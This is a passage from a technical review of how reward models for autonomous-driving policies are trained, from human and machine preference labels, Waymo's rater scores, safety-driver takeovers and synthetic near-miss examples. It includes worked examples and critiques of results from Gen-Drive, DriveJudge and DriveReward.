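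Recorded drives lose points in such ratings. In a dataset from Waymo, people rated alternative trajectories for difficult scenes from 0 to 10. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recorded drive earns 8.13 on a score based on those ratings. It calls the recorded drive the human-driven demonstration, but *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the dataset, says the recordings mix manual and autonomous driving.

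The drawback is that somebody has to generate the alternatives, and the labels cover only the ones that the judge saw.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The simplest thing to ask a judge is which of two trajectories is better. Huang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Gen-Drive*, favour comparisons because even people find it hard to put an accurate reward value on a scene. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such comparisons to a reward:

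$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(R_A - R_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that the judge prefers A. R_A and R_B are the reward model's scores for the two trajectories, and the sigmoid function σ turns their difference into a number between 0 and 1. This is the maximum-entropy model with two candidates, since dividing the numerator and denominator of exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) by exp(R_A) gives σ(R_A − R_B).

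*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) writes out the training procedure for driving. Annotators see two rollouts and pick the more ethically appropriate one. The reward model scores every state and action, and R is the sum over the rollout. Training then minimises the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities and the labels:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log P_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - P_i)\,\big]$$

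where y_i is 1 if the annotator preferred A in pair i and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.1 and B a score of 1.0. The gap is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is 0.75, so the model predicts that three in four judges will choose A. A label for A adds 0.29 to the loss before averaging, and a label for B adds 1.39. The table gives the total loss on this pair for different gaps, first when three judges all choose A and then when a fourth judge chooses B.

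| Labels | Gap 0 | Gap 1.1 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for A | 2.08 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Three for A, one for B | 2.77 | 2.25 | 3.19 |

With only the three labels for A, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so training on this pair alone would widen the gap forever. Adding the label for B puts the lowest loss at σ(gap) = 3/4, which is a gap of log 3, or about 1.1. There, each of the three labels for A contributes a gradient of size 0.25 that widens the gap, and the label for B contributes one of size 0.75 that narrows it, so they balance.

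If a developer keeps only the majority's answer, the pair carries a single label for A, and no dissenting labels remain to limit the reward gap. A close call then gets the same kind of label as an obvious one. Mistakes on obvious pairs are harmful for a different reason, which is that a contrary label pushes e^gap times as hard as an agreeing one. At a gap of 5, one mistaken label pushes as hard as about 148 correct ones.

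The loss also doesn't specify which part of the trajectory led to the label. If the expert rejected B because it brakes hard in its third second, the model can learn that only from comparisons across many pairs. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets more information from each pair by asking people to record the reasons for their choice. The reward model learns to predict those reasons as well as a reward for each step.

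People in that setup compare clips with the same start, goal and obstacles, so they can't prefer a worse driver just because its scene was easier. But like inverse reinforcement learning, comparisons within a scene provide no evidence about whether one scene is better to be in than another.

### Gen-Drive and its machine-made preferences

Gen-Drive goes through all three stages of the pipeline and trains its reward model on preference pairs. Its policy is a diffusion model that generates five-second futures for the car and the surrounding traffic together. Huang, Weng and colleagues first trained this policy by imitation on 450,000 recorded segments from OpenScene, a compact subset of nuPlan. The inputs are vehicle tracks and maps, with no camera images.

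To get pairs of plans worth comparing, they extracted 32 typical five-second destinations from the recordings and steered the diffusion model towards each one, producing 32 plans per scene, with the other road users reacting to each. The labelling pipeline takes two plans at a time, measures how much they differ, and checks each for collisions and for leaving the road. If these checks don't settle the comparison, the vision-language model GPT-4o picks the better plan or labels the two equally good. Its input is a front camera image, a bird's-eye drawing of each future, the two plans as lists of coordinates, and an instruction to consider traffic rules and interactions with other vehicles.

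The dataset has 5,000 scenes with 50 comparisons each, or 250,000 pairs. Huang, Weng and colleagues refer to it at one point as a dataset of human preferences, but no person compares the plans in the pipeline they describe. **The labels come from fixed checks and from GPT-4o's predictions of which plan a human would prefer.** The one GPT-4o answer they print is not very reassuring, because it favours the plan whose waypoints spread and curve more on the grounds that this reflects responsiveness to traffic, and a plan that curves more is not necessarily better.

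The reward model, called a scene evaluator, takes the generated future and the map as input. A transformer encodes all the vehicles and map elements, and a second transformer uses the car's own plan to gather the information relevant to that plan. The model outputs a score and also reconstructs the car's plan, an extra task added to stabilise training. The score is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(R_accepted − R_rejected), where R is the score.

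In the last stage, Gen-Drive treats the diffusion model's ten refinement steps as ten actions and gives the reward after the last one. For each update, the policy generates a batch of futures, and the algorithm normalizes their rewards by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. The update makes futures with above-average rewards more likely. Gen-Drive uses an additional loss term to pull the generated movements back towards the recorded ones, instead of a KL penalty towards a reference policy.

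Huang, Weng and colleagues tested the result in closed loop on nuPlan, with the other traffic repeating its recorded movements. In the table, "one plan" means the policy generates a single future and follows it, and "best of 16" means a scorer picks one of 16 futures.

| Version | nuPlan score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only, one plan | 0.826 |
| Imitation only, best of 16 by PDM score | 0.809 |
| Imitation only, best of 16 by learned reward | 0.851 |
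| Fine-tuned on PDM score, one plan | 0.855 |
| Fine-tuned on learned reward, one plan | 0.863 |
| Fine-tuned on learned reward, best of 16 by learned reward | 0.875 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 0.912 |

The learned reward improved the policy both as a selector and as a training signal. Its lead over the PDM score as a training signal is 0.008, which is too small to mean much without repeated runs. The nuPlan score is rule-based, so these results aren't evidence that people would prefer the fine-tuned driving. Huang, Weng and colleagues discount PDM-Closed's higher score because that planner was designed around nuPlan's metrics and may not drive like a human. They may be right, but they would need a test with human judges to support this.

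Fine-tuning beyond 1,000 steps made the policy worse. With 16 candidates, the score was 0.844 after 500 steps, 0.875 after 1,000, 0.846 after 1,500 and 0.812 after 2,000, which is lower than before fine-tuning. Huang, Weng and colleagues suspect that the policy had begun to exploit the reward model. They stopped at 1,000 steps because of these results, so the headline score benefits from a stopping point chosen on the same benchmark.

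### TrajHF and human feedback without a reward model

The title of Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggests the same recipe with people in place of GPT-4o. Their system, TrajHF, does fine-tune a diffusion policy by reinforcement learning, but it doesn't train a separate reward model. The reward is the closeness of a generated trajectory to a recorded human one:

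$$R = -(0.5\, d_{\text{avg}} + 0.5\, d_{\text{final}})$$

Here d_avg is an average distance along the whole trajectory and d_final is the distance at its last point.

The human feedback is in the choice of recordings. Li, Ren and colleagues wanted the policy to drive more aggressively, for instance by overtaking a cyclist instead of following behind. Searching for suitable scenes by hand proved too slow, so they took records of drivers taking over from the system and sorted them into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". The classes helped them write rules or train models to find similar scenes in a large archive. Software marked the frame where the driver begins the relevant manoeuvre, and people spot-checked the results. The dataset has 4,489 clips.

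The training label is a demonstration in a chosen style, such as aggressive driving. For each scene, the policy samples eight trajectories, and the algorithm makes those closest to the demonstrated path more likely. A small behaviour-cloning term keeps the policy near its pretrained version. No human ranks the eight samples, and an aggressive overtake that differs from the recorded one still gets a lower reward.

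In the evaluation, five professional annotators compared trajectories from two models without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better fitted the intended style or declared a tie. They judged the reinforcement-trained policy at least as good as the pretrained one in 75 percent of cases, against 65 percent for a policy fine-tuned on the same clips by ordinary imitation. Ties count in a model's favour, so a policy identical to the pretrained one would score 100 percent. The annotators preferred the pretrained policy outright in about 25 percent of cases against the reinforcement-trained policy and 35 percent against the imitation-tuned one. The 199 test clips came from scenes where the pretrained policy had clearly missed the intended style, which made it easier for both fine-tuned policies to look good.

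Li, Ren and colleagues used human judges because they had found that a trajectory's distance from a recorded path is a poor indicator of whether it overtakes. Their reward nevertheless measures that distance. It seems to have worked on average, perhaps because every reference path in the fine-tuning data is aggressive, but the policy cannot learn from this reward why a human would accept one overtake and reject another.

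The paper also reports a PDMS of 94.0 on NAVSIM. This score measures the trajectory generator, using the best of 100 samples and no pretraining on the company's own driving data, so it is not evidence that the human feedback helps.

### Rated trajectories and Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

Ratings carry more information than comparisons, provided that a 7 means roughly the same thing each time. WOD-E2E, the Waymo dataset, has 4,021 recorded segments of rare situations, including construction zones, animals on the road and difficult merges. Xu, Lin and colleagues had trained raters label them in four steps:

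1. The rater watches the segment and finds the earliest moment when the critical event is visible and the car has begun to respond.
2. A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 trajectories from that moment. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and usually passes on fewer than 12.
3. The rater picks three. At least one has to be appropriate driving, and the others should represent different and possibly worse behaviour.
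4. The rater scores each of the three from 0 to 10.

Every trajectory starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. The rater can deduct more when several faults occur together. These labels are human judgements, but the points scheme fixes some of the trade-offs in advance. Taken literally, it deducts as many points for unnecessary braking plus slow progress as for breaking a traffic law.

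A developer could train a reward model on such ratings by minimising the squared difference between R(τ) and the rating. But the public ratings cover only the 479 validation segments, with three rated trajectories each, or 1,437 in total. Waymo keeps the test ratings private, and the training segments have none. Xu, Lin and colleagues instead use the ratings in a fixed formula, the Rater Feedback Score (RFS), which scores a new trajectory by its distance from the segment's three rated ones.

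Around each rated trajectory the formula places an acceptance region, at two times only. Its size depends on the starting speed of the rated trajectory. These are the limits at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or faster:

| Time | Sideways error allowed | Error allowed along the path |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

The limits shrink as the speed falls and are half as large below 1.4 metres per second. A prediction inside the region gets the full rating s. Outside it, the score falls off exponentially:

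$$\text{score} = s \times 0.1^{\max(m - 1,\ 0)}$$

where m is the larger of the two errors, each divided by its limit. A prediction that misses by twice the limit gets a tenth of the rating. The formula takes the best score among the three rated trajectories at each time, averages the two times, and raises the result to 4 if it is lower.

Suppose that a rater gave the merge behind the lorry a 9, and that the other two rated trajectories are too far from the policy's plan to affect its score. The plan follows the same line as the merge at motorway speed, but after three seconds it is 5 metres ahead of the rated trajectory. Then m is 1.25, and the score at that time is 9 × 0.1^0.25, or 5.1. After five seconds the plan is 7 metres ahead, just within the limit, so it scores the full 9. The RFS is the average of the two scores, 7.0.

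The floor of 4 discards information from low ratings. If a rater gave a 1 to squeezing in and the policy does exactly that, the policy's RFS is 4, the same as for a plan that resembles none of the rated trajectories. A reward model trained on the raw ratings could learn the difference. The formula also allows two explanations for the recorded drives' score of 8.13. Raters may have preferred another manoeuvre, or the recording may have shown the right manoeuvre but fallen just outside the region around the best-rated trajectory.

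Even so, RFS measures something that distance from the recording doesn't. Across 19 submissions to the benchmark, Xu, Lin and colleagues found only a rough relationship between RFS and distance error. A method called WayNet had one of the smallest distance errors but a much lower RFS than most. To check the score, they made changes to a baseline model that they expected to help, such as adding more cameras, and its RFS rose from 7.14 to 7.39. A more direct check would be to have new raters judge the model's own trajectories and compare their ratings with the formula's.

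Some developers use RFS as the reward. Poutine was trained this way and scored 7.99, while AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path, scored 7.56. Xu, Lin and colleagues attribute Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning mainly to its reward. That is plausible, but the benchmark evaluates Poutine with the same score it was trained on. Lu, Huang and colleagues changed the RFS formula before training on it because they saw ways a policy could exploit the original.

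### Takeovers by a safety driver

A takeover shows that the driver rejected what the policy was doing, and the driver's steering and braking show a better response. It also happens in a state that the policy reached by itself, where demonstrations are scarce.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, turn these events into preference pairs. Their method, PPL, works in the driving simulator MetaDrive:

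1. The policy proposes an action, and a simple predictor computes where the car will be over the next ten steps (one second) if it holds that action.
2. The screen shows the predicted path to a human expert. If it leads to a crash or off the road, the expert takes over with a gamepad for those ten steps.
3. The algorithm records that the expert's action is better than the policy's, both in the current state and in the first four predicted states.
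4. The policy trains on these pairs and also copies the expert's actions by behaviour cloning.

The loss on the pairs has the Bradley-Terry form:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a^+ \mid s) - \beta \log \pi(a^- \mid s)\big)$$

with a⁺ the expert's action, a⁻ the policy's rejected action, and β a constant that the paper sets to 0.1. The policy's own log-probabilities appear where the rewards R_A and R_B would be. **PPL therefore produces no reward network.** It updates the policy directly, as direct preference optimisation does, and leaves nothing that could separately score another policy's driving.

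The method's main idea is to copy the label to predicted states, but this is also its main source of wrong labels. If the policy is drifting towards a barrier, the expert will intervene early, while the car is still safe. Without the predicted states, the policy would never learn what to do closer to the barrier. But a correction that is right when the expert intervenes may be wrong half a second later. In the experiments, success rose as the number of labelled future states increased from two to four, and eventually fell as more were added.

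A human expert supervised 10,000 steps of driving and was in control for 2,900 of them. The trained policy then completed 76 percent of test drives without help, while the expert completed 95 percent. The strongest competing takeover method reached 46 percent and needed 4,900 steps of human control. A policy trained by behaviour cloning on 20,000 steps of the expert's driving completed none of the test drives.

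Cai and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. In these runs, a trained network replaced the human. A rule made it take over whenever the predicted path led to a crash, left the road or was too slow.

| Training signal | Test success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81% |
| Behaviour cloning on the expert's actions only | 42% |
| Random actions in place of the rejected ones | 38% |
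| Preference pairs without behaviour cloning | 4% |

The third row gives the most direct evidence that a judgement helps by identifying the specific mistake. When a random action was used as the rejected one, success fell by more than half, even though the policy still learned which action the expert preferred. The last row shows that information about the mistake isn't enough on its own, probably because a pair only requires the expert's action to become more likely than the rejected one, and the policy can satisfy that while drifting towards some third action.

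Other methods handle takeovers differently. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) trains a proxy value function, a network that estimates how well an action fits the human's intentions, and uses it instead of a reward function. TakeAD, described in the survey by Yang and colleagues, builds preference pairs from takeovers and disengagements to improve a policy already trained by imitation. The same pairs could in principle train a reward model, but Yang and colleagues note that preference methods in driving usually don't train one.

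Real takeovers are harder to interpret than simulated ones. When DriveIRL drove the Las Vegas Strip with its safety filter, the test rules required every takeover that occurred, so a learner that treated takeovers as evidence of bad driving would have penalised acceptable driving. Li, Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by using only takeovers that concerned driving style. The absence of a takeover is also ambiguous, since a driver may tolerate a clumsy merge that isn't dangerous. The correction itself may be poor, because someone who grabs the wheel in alarm rarely drives their best. PPL assumes that the expert always knows and performs the right action, which Cai and colleagues list as a limitation. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) describes its takeover data as imperfect in its full title.

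### Disagreement, and judging from outside the car

Two judges can disagree about a pair of trajectories because the trajectories are about equally good or because the judges want different things. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases alike. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives an example from text summaries, where annotators split 11 to 11 on one pair and were unanimous on another. The model fits the split pair best by giving both summaries the same reward. That is correct if all the annotators were nearly indifferent, but misleading if half strongly preferred one summary and half strongly preferred the other.

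Suppose that six in ten people choose a brisk merge over waiting in 90 percent of comparisons, and the other four choose waiting just as often. Overall, the brisk merge wins 58 percent of comparisons, so the learned reward gap between the two is log(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. The gap would be the same if everyone mildly preferred the brisk merge. A policy that maximises this reward merges briskly every time, so four in ten passengers get the ride they nearly always reject.

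Developers can instead learn a separate reward for each person. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) trains one reward model per annotator and another on everyone's labels, although the labels describe how interactive a scene is, not how well anyone drives. Personal models need enough labels from each person, and a company still has to decide whose model goes into the car. TrajHF avoids averaging across people by fine-tuning on one named style. This makes the choice explicit, but what the policy learns as "aggressive" then depends on whoever defined and checked the scenes.

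Another response is to reduce disagreement before training or testing. Waymo's points scheme does so by telling raters what to count. *DriveJudge* (2026) removed pairs without a clear preference when it tested on data from *DriveCritic* (2025). It describes the labels in that data as generated by GPT-4 and verified by humans. Cleaner labels give a fairer test of whether an evaluator gets clear cases right, but little evidence about close calls. Fixed rules can already catch collisions, so close calls are much of the reason for learning a reward.

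Most of these judges also sit in front of a screen. Waymo's raters can move back and forth through a 20-second scene, with camera images, a map and every road user marked. They see how each candidate trajectory plays out against the recorded traffic, so they have information that no driver has at the moment of decision. They can also misjudge a trajectory because the replayed traffic can't yield to the car, a problem Huang, Wu and Lv also had with their highway rewards.

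Raters watching on a screen also can't feel the ride. They can see that a trajectory brakes late, but have to guess whether the braking would press a passenger into the seat belt. None of the five criteria in Waymo's scheme is comfort itself, although unnecessary or sudden braking comes close. Xu, Lin and colleagues defend putting safety first, since comfort matters little when the car has to avoid a falling scooter. But in an ordinary merge, where all the candidates are safe, comfort may be the main difference between a good trajectory and a bad one.

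## Building the reward network and choosing its training examples

A policy in training generates far more trajectories than experts can judge, so the reward network has to generalise from the trajectories in its training data. Its developers therefore have to decide what information it receives, what form its scores take, and where to get enough examples of bad driving to train it.

### What goes in and what comes out

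A reward network needs a description of the scene, the car's own speed and acceleration, and the candidate trajectory, usually as a list of positions and headings. The main choice is how to describe the scene. Gen-Drive uses vehicle tracks, which other software has to produce first. Its evaluator therefore receives exact distances, such as the gap behind a lorry, whereas IRL-VLA's reward model has to estimate them from camera images, which need no annotation.

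The choice of cameras matters too. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to score trajectories from the front camera alone, which they list as a limitation. On the slip road, that camera shows the lorry but not the van coming up behind it in the next lane, so the model's score can't reliably reflect whether a merge would cut the van off. *Driving on Registers* provides some evidence that the other views help. Its planner generates trajectories mostly from the front view, even for left turns, but its scorer uses the left or rear cameras when a trajectory turns sharply or risks a collision.

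The output can be a single score, as in Gen-Drive, or several sub-scores that a fixed formula combines. A vision-language model can also write out its reasoning and end with the scores. Sub-scores let a developer check which fault lowered the reward, but combining them can introduce an error of its own. Suppose the network gives squeezing in ahead of the van a 60 percent chance of avoiding a collision and a 60 percent chance of keeping the time-to-collision margin, with everything else perfect. The PDMS formula then gives

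$$0.6 \times \frac{5 + 5 \times 0.6 + 2}{12} = 0.5$$

But a merge that avoids the collision may also keep the margin. If the two always occur together, the plan scores 1 in 60 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, so its expected score is 0.6. Multiplying the predictions treats related faults as independent and scores risky plans slightly too low.

### Small scoring heads

DrivoR, the system in *Driving on Registers*, has a small scorer that learned to copy a rule-based score. Its labels are the PDMS sub-scores that NAVSIM's simulator computes for each trajectory, and no human judges any of them. The system works in four steps:

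1. A pretrained image network processes four camera images and compresses each into 16 vectors, called registers.
2. A decoder uses these 64 vectors to generate 64 candidate trajectories.
3. A separate scoring decoder turns each finished trajectory into a new vector and uses it to gather relevant information from the registers.
4. Six small output layers each predict one sub-score.

The scorer learns by minimizing the cross-entropy between its predictions and the simulator's values. The whole system has about 40 million parameters and takes 110 milliseconds per pass on a data-centre GPU, compared with 400 for a larger planner called GTRS. Compressing the full set of about 16,000 scene vectors to 64 lowers DrivoR's PDMS score only from 90.2 to 90.0.

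The design of the scorer makes a larger difference, as these validation results show.

| Scorer | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Shares one decoder with the trajectory generator | 84.7 |
| Has its own decoder, but is not isolated from the generator | 86.8 |
| Has its own decoder and receives only the finished trajectory | 90.0 |
| The same, but predicts one overall score instead of six | 88.2 |

In the better versions of DrivoR, training the scorer also leaves the trajectory generator unchanged. This separation would also help a reward model, because reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy, and a scorer that relied on the policy's internal features would have to handle those changes. DrivoR uses its scorer only to pick a trajectory. Developers can change the weights on the six sub-scores after training, and a version tuned for safety drove more cautiously and made less progress.

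DrivoR's PDMS results use the same score that its scorer learned to predict. The same model was also given a harder test, without retraining, in HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator. It completed only 49.8 percent of the road on average, though this was more than the other policies in the comparison.

Training a scorer can take even less compute if the planner already exists. In *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) froze two published planners and trained nine small networks on each planner's internal scene features, one for each EPDMS sub-score. The labels again come from the simulator. Training takes about 50 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Using this scorer to choose among each planner's own proposals raised EPDMS from 88.3 to 89.7 for DiffusionDrive and from 89.5 to 90.1 for MeanFuser.

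### Vision-language models as judges

A small reward head can learn to score only the qualities someone has labelled. A vision-language model starts with general knowledge about red lights, solid lines and police officers' hand signals, and it can explain its score in words. Developers can check the explanation for signs of a mistake, although a plausible explanation doesn't prove the score is right.

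The extra knowledge makes scoring slower. DriveReward's model has a billion parameters, about 25 times as many as all of DrivoR, and it generates its reasoning one token at a time for each trajectory. Speed matters even more on board the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes vision-language models as good at high-level reasoning but too slow for real-time control and, on their own, not spatially aware enough.

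Poor spatial awareness is a serious weakness in a model that judges driving, because a few centimetres can separate a near miss from a crash. Chen and colleagues tested six general-purpose vision-language models without fine-tuning. The best was right about collisions in 64.2 percent of cases, and the two smallest in about 30 percent. On whether a trajectory stays on the road, all six were right between 59 and 64 percent of the time. They did better on traffic law, with accuracy of up to 80.6 percent.

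*DriveJudge* divides the work to avoid this weakness. Its vision-language model decides which driving rules are relevant in a scene, and fixed functions then compute the scores from exact positions. If the car has to cross the lane centre to get round a parked van, the model can switch off the lane-keeping rule. The final score is a weighted average of the rules that remain:

$$S = \frac{\sum_m g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m g_m w_m}$$

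Here s_m is the score from rule m, w_m is its weight, and g_m is the model's estimate of its relevance, between 0 and 1. To create the training labels, people judged whether recorded human driving was reasonable in its context. If they approved a clip that a rule had scored low, the label switches that rule off for the clip. A second round of training rewards the model when its scores agree with preferences between pairs of trajectories.

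On 1,083 test clips, DriveJudge's larger version had an AUC of 78.9, meaning that a random reasonable clip had a 78.9% chance of scoring higher than a random unreasonable one. Guessing gives 50. EPDMS had an AUC of 57.7, and two general-purpose models asked to judge directly, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4, had 56.6 and 48.6. The test is hard on EPDMS by design, because the dataset consists of clips where human driving scored low on its rules. DriveJudge also had the advantage of training on similar clips. Still, the general-purpose models' weak results suggest that context alone is not enough to judge driving well.

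In this design, the vision-language model can switch off a rule that should have applied. The design also needs the positions of other vehicles and a lane map, so it can't score a recording that has only camera images.

### Why a reward model needs bad driving

If every merge in the training data is safe, a network can minimise its loss by predicting "no collision" for everything. That prediction is useless in reinforcement learning, where the policy will sometimes try to squeeze in front of a van. The network needs examples of both acceptable and unacceptable driving, close to the boundary between them, because two trajectories a few centimetres apart can have opposite labels if only one touches the van.

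Human recordings contain few driving failures. DriveJudge searched an archive of more than 300,000 20-second clips for them by selecting segments where the human driver scored low on EPDMS rules. Even after that selection, people judged only 15.3 percent of the 33,577 two-second samples to be driving failures. The rest were mostly sensible departures from the rules. The failures are real, but too few to show a network many different ways of getting the same merge wrong.

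Planners' failed proposals are another source of training examples. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that 16.6 percent of DiffusionDrive's proposals on the training scenes failed the collision check, as did 8.4 percent of MeanFuser's. However, a planner's proposals tend to cluster together, so they seldom show where a safe trajectory becomes unsafe. A developer who wants examples near that boundary has to create or search for them.

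### Retrieved, perturbed and invented failures

One way to search for failures is to run a large fixed set of trajectories, called a vocabulary, in the simulator. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) runs 16,000 trajectories and keeps the failures that lie close to the human's path. It found at least one usable failure for 85.8 percent of its training scenes. The labels come from NAVSIM's rules with replayed traffic. The method trains a policy to steer away from these failures rather than training a reward model, but a reward model could learn from the same examples.

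Because the vocabulary is the same for every scene, whether it contains a narrow miss for a particular merge is a matter of luck. Li, Zhang and colleagues instead start from the human's own path and shift it in small steps until it breaks a rule. They build up the shift smoothly over the first ten metres, so the car still starts from its real position. Suppose the human driver on the slip road came within 1.6 metres of the road's edge. Their formula then asks for these four copies:

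| Trajectory | Distance from the edge | Label for staying on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Human's path | 1.60 m inside | 1 |
| Copy 1 | 0.48 m inside | 1 |
| Copy 2 | 0.16 m outside | 0 |
| Copy 3 | 0.40 m outside | 0 |
| Copy 4 | 0.80 m outside | 0 |

A similar set of copies moves the car forward along its path towards the vehicle ahead. One copy stops half a metre short of that vehicle's bumper, and three others overlap the vehicle by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 metres. The simulator has to check each shift, because its model of the car doesn't follow the planned points exactly and can smooth out a small deviation. If no allowed shift reaches the target, the method leaves that copy out.

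Li, Zhang and colleagues then compared these examples with the same number of randomly sampled ones. All figures are EPDMS averages over three training runs.

| Scorer's training data | DiffusionDrive | MeanFuser |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's proposals only | 89.71 | 90.12 |
| With random examples added | 89.72 | 90.22 |
| With designed near misses and violations added | 90.05 | 90.41 |
| Best available proposal every time | 95.87 | 94.33 |

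More data alone helped little, and the designed examples helped more. The gains were still small, closing 6 to 7 percent of the gap to the best available choice. They came mainly from staying on the road and avoiding collisions, while progress and lane keeping got slightly worse. Because the copies all begin as a human path, they also provide little information about strange manoeuvres that no human would start.

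The other road users in these examples still replay the recording. *RISE* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead generates new events. It gives a video model one frame of a real scene and a description of an incident, and the model produces ten seconds of video in which the incident happens. Human annotators remove badly distorted clips, mark the frame where the incident begins, and record whether the car or someone else caused it. The resulting dataset, CounterDrive, has 7,445 training clips.

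RISE trains an evaluator to estimate risk using pairs of real and generated clips. From the incident onwards, the loss pushes the estimated risk of the generated clip above that of the real one by a set margin. Humans label when an incident happens and who caused it, while a fixed geometric formula calculates the numerical risk for real scenes. Lu, Yao and colleagues report that the generated clips help the evaluator recognise hazards better. However, the riskier clip in these pairs is always the generated one, so the evaluator could learn to associate danger with the look of generated video.

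All of these methods take the least work when a program can label the results, because a simulator can score thousands of altered merges overnight, while a human expert has to look at each one. This is probably one reason so many reward models copy rule-based scores.

### DriveReward's data and labels

DriveReward, from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Xiaomi, combines several of these techniques. Its dataset uses scenes from NAVSIM's training set and takes candidate trajectories from three places:

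- the recorded human paths;
- a bank of trajectories, from which software retrieves ones that suit the car's current motion;
- the outputs of planners, so that the model also trains on the kind of trajectory a policy produces.

Chen and colleagues give the size of the dataset as 200,000 samples in one place and 300,000 in another. Each trajectory has seven scores.

| Score | Values | Source of the label |
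|---|---|---|
| No collision, drivable area, progress, time to collision, comfort | as in PDMS | NAVSIM's formulas |
| Command following | 0, 1 | a rule that compares the endpoint with the human's |
| Legality | 0, ½, 1 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a large vision-language model |

The command-following score covers a gap in PDMS, which can give a car full marks for safe driving even if it goes straight on at a fork where the navigation system told it to bear right. The new score is 0 if the trajectory ends too far to one side of where the human driver ended up. About 30 percent of the training trajectories fail this check.

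Qwen3.5 scores legality from the front image with the trajectory drawn on it. Software also marks where the formulas found a collision or a departure from the road. The model assigns 0 for running a red light, ½ for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. It also explains the scores from the formulas. DriveReward later learns to write such explanations before its own scores, but Qwen3.5 wrote the training explanations to justify scores it had already been given.

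None of the seven labels is an expert judgement, because nobody rates or compares the candidate trajectories. The recorded drives do affect the command-following label, since the human driver's endpoint defines the right answer.

### DriveReward's training and accuracy

The reward model starts from InternVL3-1B, a small general-purpose vision-language model. In the first training stage, it learns from 800,000 driving questions and answers drawn from ten existing datasets. In the second, it learns to evaluate the trajectories in the DriveReward dataset. An additional loss pulls some of its internal features towards those of VGGT, a network trained on three-dimensional geometry, to improve its spatial understanding. DriveReward trains on images without the marks that helped Qwen3.5.

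Chen and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 samples from NAVSIM's test set. The first row of the table shows the best result in each column among the six general-purpose models.

| Model | Collisions | Drivable area | Command | Legality | Mean error in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best without fine-tuning | 64.2% | 63.9% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 0.55 |
| InternVL3-1B, fine-tuned | 72.2% | 75.6% | 95.5% | 92.2% | 0.34 |
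| DriveReward | 80.6% | 81.2% | 99.9% | 97.6% | 0.23 |
| DriveReward without reasoning text | 71.3% | 73.6% | 100.0% | – | 0.42 |

The reasoning text makes a large difference, even though Qwen3.5 wrote it with access to the answers. Skipping the first training stage lowers collision accuracy on this test only from 80.6 to 80.5 percent. Without the geometry loss, collision accuracy is 79.0 percent.

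The highest accuracies, which are on the legality rules, are the least informative. Chen and colleagues report that few trajectories in the training data break these rules, and if the test data are similar, a model that labeled every trajectory legal would also do well. The model is wrong about collisions for one trajectory in five, which is a large error for a reward. Because PDMS multiplies by the collision score, one wrong prediction can reduce an excellent reward to zero or hide a crash.

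### What happened when policies trained on it

Despite these errors, reinforcement learning with DriveReward improved all three policies that Chen and colleagues tried. They computed the reward by applying the PDMS formula to the model's predicted sub-scores.

| PDMS on NAVSIM | Imitation only | Learned reward | Rule-based PDMS as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 80.8 | 82.2 | 83.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
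| DiffusionDriveV2 | 89.1 | 90.7 | – |

The learned reward raised PDMS by 1.2 to 1.6 points. For the two InternVL3 policies, the gain was about half of what the PDMS formula produced when used directly as the reward. A noisy reward can still help because errors with no consistent direction tend to average out over many samples. But the reward model was trained to predict PDMS, so these gains show that it copied the formula well enough to be useful, not that people would prefer the driving.

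Bench2Drive is a better test of transfer because DriveReward had learned to score trajectories only in real scenes. Chen and colleagues trained an InternVL3-8B policy on Bench2Drive's data by imitation and then improved it with three different rewards.

| Reward | Driving score | Success rate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| PDMS predicted by DriveReward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
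| Rule-based PDMS | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rule-based PDMS with DriveReward's command and legality scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The learned reward achieved about three-quarters of the formula's gain in driving score in a simulated world for which it had no labelled trajectories. This supports using it where the formula isn't available. The policy's driving also became much less comfortable, but comfort fell even further with the rule-based reward, so errors in the network are probably not the main cause. PDMS gives comfort a small weight, and nearly every NAVSIM trajectory passes its comfort check, so the reward may do little to discourage rough driving outside NAVSIM.

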